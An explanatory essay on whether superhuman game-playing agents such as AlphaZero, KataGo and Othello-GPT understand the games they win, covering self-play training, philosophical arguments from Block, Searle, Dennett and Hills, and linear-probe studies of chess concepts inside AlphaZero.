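# Do superhuman game-playing agents understand the games they win?

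## How do these agents learn to win?

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess and Go. Researchers call an agent superhuman when it beats the best human players in ordinary matches, though it may still make mistakes or play some positions poorly. Chess programs reached this level around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov, and Go programs followed about two decades later.

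Deep Blue and its successors evaluated positions using features that strong players and programmers had built by hand. AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo learn their own evaluations, mostly through self-play (games against copies of themselves). Whether they understand the games they win is an open question, and the evidence is mixed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes traces of human chess concepts in a network trained without any human games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy that beats top Go engines and that a person can learn and carry out unaided.

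### The rules of Go, Othello and Hex

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones never move. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board.

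An eye is an empty point surrounded by one group. An opponent's stone placed there has no liberties, so the move helps the opponent only if it captures the surrounding group. A group with two eyes is safe, or "living", because filling one eye always leaves the other as a liberty. A "dead" group can neither make two eyes nor escape, and human players usually leave it on the board until the game ends, then agree to remove it.

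A game of Go ends when both players pass. Each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the player who moves second gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo). Programs cannot discuss which groups are dead, so AlphaZero and KataGo train under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a ruleset for computers that counts every stone still on the board as alive, with a small exception in KataGo's version.

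Othello uses an 8 by 8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Players must place each new disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another disc of their own, and the trapped discs flip colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. A disc can flip many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour occupies a given square.

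Hex has the simplest aim. Two players take turns filling cells of a hexagonal grid, and there are no captures. Each player owns two opposite edges of the board, and the first to join them with an unbroken chain of their own cells wins.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a top Go professional, winning four of five games against Lee Sedol. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward, here the result of the game), AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero replaced them with self-play.

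AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It uses one algorithm for all three games but trains a separate network for each.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine trained the same way. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, call it the strongest neural chess engine available. The version they study is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It processes the board's 64 squares the way a language model processes words.

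KataGo is an open-source Go engine. Wu's original version surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Volunteers have continued its training in a public run since November 2020. That run has produced more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's website. It began moving to transformer networks in August 2026.

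### The training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the AlphaZero method. Its central component is a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move. The value head gives one number, v, which estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network's weights are random before training, so neither output is useful yet.

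The agent chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to explore continuations. The search starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network then outputs a policy and a value for that position, and the search adds the value to a running average for each move on the line. It then returns to the current position and repeats the process. Each pass is called a visit (also a "simulation" or "playout"), and AlphaZero made 800 of them for every move it played in training.

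Which line the search follows depends on a balance between what looks good and what it has neglected. In KataGo, Wu has the search pick, at each step, the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

where V is the average value found below the move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, and the total runs over all the moves available at that point. Suppose there are two moves, A and B, and the policy gives each 0.5. After 16 visits A has had ten, with an average value of 0.3, and B has had six, with an average of 0.2. The formula gives 0.50 for A and about 0.51 for B, so B gets the next visit although it looks worse so far. As visits pile up the second term shrinks and the averages take over. With an even policy and 800 visits, a steady gap of only about 0.07 between the two averages ends in a split of roughly 640 visits to 160.

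The program uses these visit counts both to choose moves and to train the policy head. In training, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, with some extra noise so that it tries unusual ones. In matches, it plays the most visited move. It also trains the policy head to match each move's share of the visits. These shares are usually a better guide to the position than the raw policy that guided the search, because that policy doesn't look ahead.

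AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way to the end, and the rules then supply the result z, again −1, 0 or +1. For every position in the game there is now a pair of targets: the visit shares π and the final result z. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error between the result and the predicted value. The second is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the policy p, summed over the moves a, and it is smallest when the two match. The third, regularisation, mildly penalises large weights.

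If the value head gave a position 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the policy gave moves A and B 50% each, but 80% of the search visits went to A and 20% to B, the second term is −(0.8 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.5), or about 0.69. The total loss before regularisation is about 1.33.

Training now follows the slope of the loss downhill. The slope with respect to v is −2 × (1 − 0.2) = −1.6, so v should rise. For the policy, the slope with respect to each move's raw score is the policy's probability minus the visit share, which is −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B. If a step of size 0.1 could change v and the raw scores directly, v would rise from 0.2 to 0.36, the probability of A would rise from 50% to 51.5%, and the loss would fall to about 1.09. The loss could not reach zero, because even a policy of exactly 80/20 leaves a cross-entropy of 0.50.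 In practice, the step changes weights that the network also uses for every other position, and AlphaZero averaged each step over 4,096 positions, so one game has very little effect.

The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better visit shares for further training. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps on 44 million games in about nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games.

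The visit shares are a better training target than the game's result. Every searched position gets its own set of visit shares, but a whole game produces only one result. Every position in the game gets that result as its label, even those where the eventual winner stood worse. Wu identifies this as a bottleneck in AlphaZero's method. His remedies include keeping most training searches short, so that the program finishes more games, and having KataGo also predict the final score and which player will own each point.

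These programs are given the rules. AlphaZero receives the current board and recent positions as input, and its search uses a perfect copy of the rules to generate continuations and score finished games. KataGo gets somewhat more help, because its input also marks which stones have one, two or three liberties and flags a common capturing sequence called a ladder. Neither program receives any advice on strategy. No term in AlphaZero's loss refers to king safety or living groups, so if the network computes anything of the kind, it learned to do so because that helped it predict results and visit shares.

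### What "superhuman" has been measured against

AlphaZero earned the label "superhuman" mostly by beating other programs. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reports a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Engines like Stockfish had surpassed the best human players years earlier, so AlphaZero's superiority to humans is hard to doubt, though the evidence is indirect. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

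Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength in several steps, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and rated it at least 4,395 on a public list of human players. They gave the same rating to the strongest network from Wu's original paper at 80,000 visits a move. The newer KataGo network, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against that older network at 1,600 visits, a deficit of about 823 points. They extrapolated that the older network would gain another 834 points going from 1,600 visits to 80,000. Subtracting both figures from 4,395 leaves the newer network at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. They estimated that it is in the world's top 500 with 8 visits a move, superhuman beyond 128,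 and more than 600 points above the best human at 512.

I would not lean on any one of those figures, and a similar exercise for AlphaZero shows why.

Wang and colleagues tried to rate a copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits. Their estimates ranged from 3,174 to 3,813, depending on which weaker program they compared it with, when the top human was rated 3,845. Another estimate, based on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, put it slightly above him. All these estimates assume that strength is transitive, so that a player who beats a second player will beat everyone the second player beats. Wang and colleagues' attack program violates that assumption, because it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. At high visit counts, KataGo's margin over humans is wide enough that its superiority in normal games is not in question.

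The ratings also show how much of the strength comes from search. Sandmann and colleagues let Leela's policy network play without search on the website Lichess, where it reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300, depending on the time limit. That is the level of a strong club player, far below a world champion. The superhuman player is the network combined with search, so researchers who look for concepts in the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) are examining a component that may be weaker than the best humans.

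### Models that only predict moves

A second kind of system learns from games without being rewarded for winning. It is a sequence model, built like a language model, that learns to continue a written list of moves. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained in *Emergent World Representations*. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Given the moves so far, it outputs a probability for each word being next, and training raises the probability of the move that came next in the record.

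Unlike AlphaZero's loss, Othello-GPT's has no term for the game's result, and it uses the recorded move in place of the visit shares. No search improves on the recorded moves, so the model can learn good play only to the extent that the games it copies contain it, and most of them contain none. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a set of about 140,000 championship games, minus some held back for testing. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues did not train the model to make good moves or to win, and these error rates measure only whether its moves are legal. A player who picked legal moves at random would also have an error rate of zero.

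So Othello-GPT is not a strong player, and results about it are not direct evidence about superhuman play. Finding the positions of the pieces somewhere in AlphaZero's network would not be surprising, because AlphaZero is given the board and the rules. Othello-GPT is given neither, and isn't even told that C4 and B4 are neighbouring squares. Yet which moves are legal depends on the colour of every disc after all the flips so far. This makes Othello-GPT a good test of whether a model keeps track of a game at all, which is a separate question from whether it plays well.

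## What could it mean to understand a game?

Suppose a Go player's opponent surrounds one of her groups, and she plays elsewhere because the group has two eyes and nobody can capture it. Most onlookers would say that she understands what she is doing. They could mean at least six things by that:

- She knows where the stones are and which moves are legal.
- She has the concept of an eye, and recognises eyes in groups that look quite different from one another.
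- She leaves the group alone because of its eyes, and not because, say, groups in the corner usually survive.
- She could judge a group whose shape she had never seen.
- She could tell a beginner why the group is safe.
- She knows what the safety is for. She wants more points than her opponent, and would give the group up if that won the game.

These usually occur together in people, so one word covers them all, but a program can have some without the others. Othello-GPT has to work out the board position, which AlphaZero is given. KataGo has no language, so it cannot tell a beginner anything. Philosophers also separate understanding how to do something from understanding why something is so. A good trumpeter understands how to play the trumpet, and in that sense KataGo understands how to play Go better than anyone alive, so the disagreement is about the other kinds of understanding.

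### Why winning does not settle it

When a person wins at the highest level, we infer that she has the game's concepts, because we know of no other way for a person to win at that level. A machine may have other ways. Millière and Buckner (2024) give an example from psychology in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a child can follow someone else's false belief, but its performance dropped sharply on slightly altered stories that called for the same inference. The original stories are a fair test of children only because of what psychologists already assume about how children solve them.

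The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. At each turn, their machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Its replies would all be sensible, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out some kinds of processing without requiring that it be human-like, and grants that Martians with a quite different psychology could be intelligent.

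He also describes a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Jones is bound to score one point out of two, but his play shows nothing about his own ability.

AlphaZero is not in Jones's position, because it learned from its own games. Block allows for this. He says that if engineers give a machine ways to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as our intelligence is our own despite our parents' efforts to develop it. KataGo also can't be a lookup table. Block accepts an estimate that his machine would need some 10^1500 stored strings, more than there are particles in the universe, but replies that it only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. A real program, however, is limited in size. Each of the 361 points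 on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements. KataGo's training games, at a few hundred moves each, contain some tens of billions of positions, so a position in the middle of a new game is almost never one that appeared in them.

For chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, though, the lookup table exists. Computers worked backwards from final positions to list the result of every such position in endgame tablebases. A program that consults one plays those endings perfectly, but few people would say that the table understands them. The table doesn't copy anyone's play either, so borrowed intelligence can't be the only problem with Block's machine. Block suspects that such a machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles, and admits that he cannot say much more.

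*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is easy to believe of a tablebase, which has no answer if we add an eighth piece or change how the knight moves. Block stipulates that his machine has no such gaps, but actual programs might, and testing them on a wide enough range of positions could expose the gaps without anyone examining how the programs work.

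### Searle's room and Turing's paper machine

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) makes a stronger claim than Block does, that no program is enough for understanding, however rich its processing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by shape. With practice, his written answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands none of them. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

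Alan Turing had already described a chess version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote in 1948 of a "paper machine", a chess program in plain language that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess.

The usual objection is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system (man, rulebook, scratch paper) understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His critics can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle replies that their only evidence for this is that the answers are right, and whether right answers show understanding is the point in dispute.

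Games are a harder case for Searle's argument than Chinese is. His argument relies on the man in the room not knowing that the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. A chess bishop refers to nothing outside the game, and anything that moves as bishops move is a bishop. Searle later imagined the man growing bored and deciding to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, and asked which meaning the symbols would then have. The question is fair for a few symbols, but an interpretation that fitted every legal move and every result would just be chess under another name. In his view, the program would still not grasp that this is a game, which people play and want to win.

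### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can calculate from its physics, reason from its design, or assume that it knows the position, wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called the third the intentional stance, and it is the only practical one against a strong program. He holds that if we can predict a system's behaviour this way, reliably and in detail, then it really does have beliefs and goals, and that no further inner fact is needed.

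Dennett also recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the code contained that rule. The habit resulted from everything else the program did, but the description was still accurate and useful. On Dennett's view, researchers who failed to find the concept of an eye in KataGo's activations would not have shown that KataGo lacked it.

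The obvious objection is that the stance works just as well on Block's machine. Dennett's defenders can answer that nobody could build that machine, and that any buildable machine with the same range would have to do something cleverer. A second difficulty applies only to superhuman agents. An amateur can predict that KataGo will win but not where it will play, so the stance gives only loose predictions. And if KataGo loses a group it could have saved, one can always add that it believed the group was safe. The stance is useful only if such additions are few and sensible. If explaining an agent's play repeatedly requires attributing beliefs that no competent player would hold, the agent does badly by Dennett's standard too.

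Dennett and Searle never settled their dispute. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that in 1987 he had quoted Searle's three-premise argument in full and shown each premise to be false, and that Searle had merely declared these points irrelevant.

### Hills on understanding why

Most philosophers agree that a person can have a correct explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills argues that the rote learner lacks a set of abilities Hills calls cognitive control. Someone who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also infer p from q and give q as the reason for p, and can do both for a similar pair, p′ and q′.

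A pupil who has memorised the caption "this group lives because it has two eyes" can repeat it. But he may still call the group alive in the next diagram, where moving one stone has left it with a single eye.

According to Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, one of the most debated issues in the philosophy of understanding is whether this kind of understanding is more than knowledge. Hills is among those who say it is. Her opponents could say that the pupil merely lacks some facts about the second diagram. This dispute matters little for game-playing agents, since on either view the way to find out whether an agent understands is to show it the second diagram.

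Hills was writing about people, and some of the abilities she describes require language, which KataGo doesn't have. But KataGo could still have the inferential abilities, which don't require language. If it grasps why the group lives, its forecast of who will own those points should change sharply when the group loses an eye and stay about the same when an irrelevant stone moves.

### Understanding inside the network

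In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to specify which inner workings would count as understanding, which Block could not do. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and propose three tiers of it. They write about language models, but the tiers apply fairly easily to game networks.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding. A network has it when a single internal feature responds to the many appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. The feature responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and it responded most strongly only to that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

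Beckmann and Queloz care about this last step because a feature that tracked the bridge but affected nothing would not count. In Millière and Buckner's analogy, someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

State-of-the-world understanding comes next, in which the network connects features into facts and updates those facts as the world changes. The paper's main example of this updating is Othello-GPT.

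The highest level is principled understanding, in which one compact mechanism produces facts that the network would otherwise have to memorise. Their example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first it memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers who trained it found that it now treated numbers as angles and added them by rotation. They switched off this mechanism, and then everything except this mechanism, which let them follow how it replaced memorisation.

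In Go, an agent would reach the lowest tier if it had a feature that represents living groups, and the middle tier if it kept a record of which groups are currently alive. The top tier would require a procedure that correctly decides whether a group of any shape lives or dies, rather than a large stock of familiar shapes.

The objection is that there may be nothing more than a large stock of heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that usually work. Critics describe language models this way, and Beckmann and Queloz concede much of the point. They call a trained model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. For example, one version of Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms that determine the final digits. It correctly answers 95, though no single part of the network does the sum.

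Finding a correct mechanism inside a network also doesn't show that it governs the output. Other researchers found a part of a language model that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid one about fruit, because mechanisms that respond to plausibility overrode the logical one.

The difference between understanding and well-organised heuristics seems to be more than a matter of wording, because the two lead to different mistakes. In Go, a procedure based on eyes works for any shape, whereas a stock of heuristics works where training has tested it and can fail on a whole class of positions in which the heuristics all favour the same wrong answer. If those positions hardly ever come up, players using either would have the same match record.

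### Do human experts pass?

Human experts rely on familiar patterns too. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master correctly placed far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost that advantage when the pieces were arranged randomly. Strong players often see a move before they can give a reason for it, and the reason they give afterwards may not be why they chose it.

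Human experts easily meet the criteria of knowing a game's rules, concepts and aim. They do less well at acting for the right reasons and explaining their moves, and their advantage shrinks in unusual positions. No grandmaster would meet a standard that forbids pattern recognition, so that standard is too strict to apply to a machine.

Beckmann and Queloz agree that using shortcuts should not by itself disqualify anyone from understanding. They distinguish people by their ability to notice when a shortcut is unreliable, override it, and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. For example, a Go player who distrusts her first impression can stop and count liberties.

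AlphaZero-type agents have a partial counterpart in search, which can lead them to choose a different move from the policy head's first choice. But if the value head makes the same error in every position along a line, more search won't correct it unless it reaches positions that the value head evaluates correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules determine the score.

### What evidence can decide

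Each of the six claims has consequences that researchers can check.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tracks the position and the rules | Its activations contain the board, and editing them changes which moves it treats as legal | Illegal moves, or edits that make no difference |
| It has the game's concepts | One feature responds to a concept across many different-looking positions | The feature responds to something simpler that usually accompanies the concept |
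| It uses them for the right reasons | Changing the feature changes its play as the concept predicts | Its play stays the same, or changes in unrelated ways |
| It can apply them in unfamiliar positions | Sound play in positions that training rarely produced | The same error throughout a describable class of positions |
| It can explain them | People who study the explanation can predict its moves or play better | The explanation doesn't match what drives its moves |
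| It grasps what the game is for | It gives up habits and material when winning requires it | It keeps pursuing what training rewarded after that has stopped helping it win |

An isolated blunder is weak evidence against understanding in any row of the table. Millière and Buckner point out that we blame people's slips on lapses of memory or attention without denying their competence, and that a machine's errors may not be conclusive either. An error that recurs whenever a certain kind of position comes up is harder to excuse.

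Nothing in the table bears on whether KataGo has conscious experience. The table can't test Searle's claim either, because that claim covers every possible program, and someone could accept favourable evidence in all six rows and still agree with him. The last row is only partly testable. Researchers can find out whether an agent's play follows the aim of the game when the aim and the training reward differ, but not whether winning matters to the agent.

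## Are human chess concepts present inside AlphaZero?

AlphaZero is a good place to look for human concepts because nobody built them into it and it learned chess only from its own games. Researchers had already found recognisable concepts in networks that label photographs or process language, but those networks learned from pictures, categories and texts that people had made.

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero in a study at DeepMind and Google, with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik as a co-author. They released the study in 2021 and published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2022. It covers only AlphaZero's neural network, not the search AlphaZero uses to choose moves.

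### Turning concepts into numbers

The researchers defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The simplest functions return 1 or 0, for example according to whether the player to move still has both bishops. Many of the more complicated ones came from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for features such as mobility, threats and king safety. The king safety formula depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, and on how well pawns shelter it. Stockfish supplied 93 concepts, many of them variants of one another, and the researchers programmed another 116, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

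In McGrath and colleagues' study, "king safety" always means Stockfish 8's formula for it. They acknowledge that no grandmaster's judgement is equivalent to Stockfish's.

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human games, with duplicates removed. Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions and tested on 30,000 others. Human games were therefore used to train the probes, but not AlphaZero.

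### How a linear probe works

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 stages, called blocks, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves AlphaZero unchanged and adjusts only w and b, so as to minimise

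average of (g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

where c is the concept's true value. The last term penalises the total size of the weights and drives most of them to zero, which is why the researchers call the probe sparse. With 16,384 weights to adjust, an unrestricted probe could fit accidents of its training positions.

Suppose a block had only three activations, and training gave a king safety probe the weights 0.5, 0 and −0.2 and the constant 0.1. For a position with activations 2, 7 and 1, the probe outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 7 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9. If Stockfish's value is 1, the error is 0.1. The score over many positions is

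r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² ÷ Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the average scores 0. If Stockfish's values for four positions are 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the probe outputs 0.9, −0.5, 1.5 and −1, the squared errors add up to 1.51 and the squared distances from the average to 10, so r² is about 0.85. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative positions and rescaled the accuracy so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% as 1.

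The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept on the output of each block, and repeated this on copies of the network saved at intervals across a million training steps. Each concept's scores form a grid that shows where in the network and when in training a linear probe can read it.

### Why the raw board is the baseline

Every concept in the study is a function of the position, so the board already contains all the information a probe needs. The network's calculations can't add information, but they can make it easier to extract. A linear probe tests whether they do, because it can do little computation of its own.

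AlphaZero's input has a separate number for each kind of piece on each square. A weighted sum of those numbers can count the queens, but it can't in general determine whether a bishop attacks a queen, because that depends on the combination of a bishop on one square, a queen on the same diagonal and nothing in between. If a probe fails on the raw board but succeeds on the activations after block 5, the first five blocks have combined this information.

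An untrained network provides a second baseline. Its random weights turn the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new ones, which might by chance make some concepts easier to read. For many concepts, McGrath and colleagues found low scores on both baselines and much higher scores after training.

### What the probes found

The researchers plot most of their scores and give few exact figures. The main exception is Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position.

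| Concept | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Queen capture | The player to move can take the opponent's queen | High accuracy, which builds up over the first blocks |
| Mate threat | The opponent could checkmate at once if it were their turn | High accuracy, which rises through the whole network |
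| Threats | Stockfish's score for threats to pieces | Relatively low, with a peak in an early block and then a drop |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's comparison of the two sides' mix of pieces | Readable in early blocks but not in the last |
| Material difference | Pawns count 1, knights and bishops 3, rooks 5, queens 9 | Readable only after training, and better in later blocks |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop | Low even at its best |

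Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the scores rose quickly over the first blocks and typically levelled off by about block 10. Simple concepts did not always come first. Litman (2026) points out in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that the bishop pair is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late blocks. A second training run from different random weights gave matching results.

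The rise over the first blocks occurs partly because each filter combines only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop on the far side of the board takes several blocks to arrive. The mate threat result is more surprising, because detecting a mate threat requires working out the opponent's possible replies. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies the same behaviour in Leela.

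When a concept becomes harder to read in later blocks, as threats and imbalance do, the network may have discarded the information after using it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A low score can also result from the probe's limits. Material difference is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it exactly from the raw board, but the sparsity penalty keeps the sparse probe from using enough of the input to do so. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty also explains why so many of the worst scores involve pawns, which are numerous and spread out.

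Probes also can't find concepts that nobody thought to label. The researchers therefore split each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any concept labels. They could interpret a few, such as a count of how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in later blocks. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches for concepts that people don't already have.

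### Do the concepts matter to AlphaZero's evaluation?

A concept that the probes can read may have nothing to do with how AlphaZero judges a position. To find out whether the two are related, the researchers tried to predict the output of the value head from concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values, and tanh squeezes the sum into the value head's range of −1 to 1. When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the weights settled after 128,000 steps near the values beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns.

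The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. In the untrained network, none of the concepts' weights differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space did by 2,000 training steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after 8,000 steps, and grew substantially only from 32,000 steps on, while imbalance hardly ever mattered.

These concept values came from Stockfish's formulas, not from AlphaZero's activations. The regression shows that AlphaZero's evaluations came to rise and fall with king safety, but it doesn't show whether the network computes king safety or something that usually accompanies it.

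Kramnik's assessment is independent of the probes. He studied 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of the network before he saw the other results. The version at 16,000 training steps evaluated material crudely, lost pieces in complicated exchanges, and lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. That version misjudged attacks on both its own king and its opponent's, and won only one game against the version at 64,000. By 128,000 steps the network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material.

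His order (material first, king safety later) matches the regression. He also thought that tactical skill came before positional skill, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers had the versions play from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the network gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. If positional skill developed later, it should have started to catch up in the second period, but it fell slightly further behind.

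### A different route from human history

AlphaZero's openings suggest that it did not retrace the history of human chess, even though people also learn about material before king safety. White has 20 possible first moves, and an even choice among them has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started with an even choice and narrowed its preferences to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Human openings instead became more varied. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, or between three and four moves.

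The comparison is slightly imperfect, as McGrath and colleagues note, because the historical record leaves out most beginners' games, while AlphaZero's record includes its own. AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that players have analysed for centuries, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to a reply called the Berlin defence, and the other two strongly preferred a pawn move. Human experts now rate the two replies about equally, though for many years they thought the Berlin slightly worse.

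### Does readable mean that AlphaZero has the concept?

One reason for doubt is that the probe might do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger in ELMo, a language model. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the model's activations. For comparison they built a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which. They defined

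selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. This second probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, still uses this measure and treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

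McGrath and colleagues used linear probes, which is the safer choice, and included a control with random labels, on which the probes scored zero everywhere. This control is weaker than it looks because they drew a new random number for each position and no position appeared in both the training and the test set, so even a probe that had memorized every training label would have scored zero. A chess version of Hewitt and Liang's control would need labels that recur across positions, such as a random number for each pair of squares that the two kings can occupy.

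Comparison with the untrained network is a better safeguard. The researchers trained the same kind of probe in the same way on AlphaZero before and after its training, so the probe alone can't account for the improvement. But the improvement may not be specific to the concept. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which. Similarly, a probe on a block of AlphaZero might score well because the block makes the placement of the pieces easier to memorise.

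*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn the random labels, since the model's activations may help. Its probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

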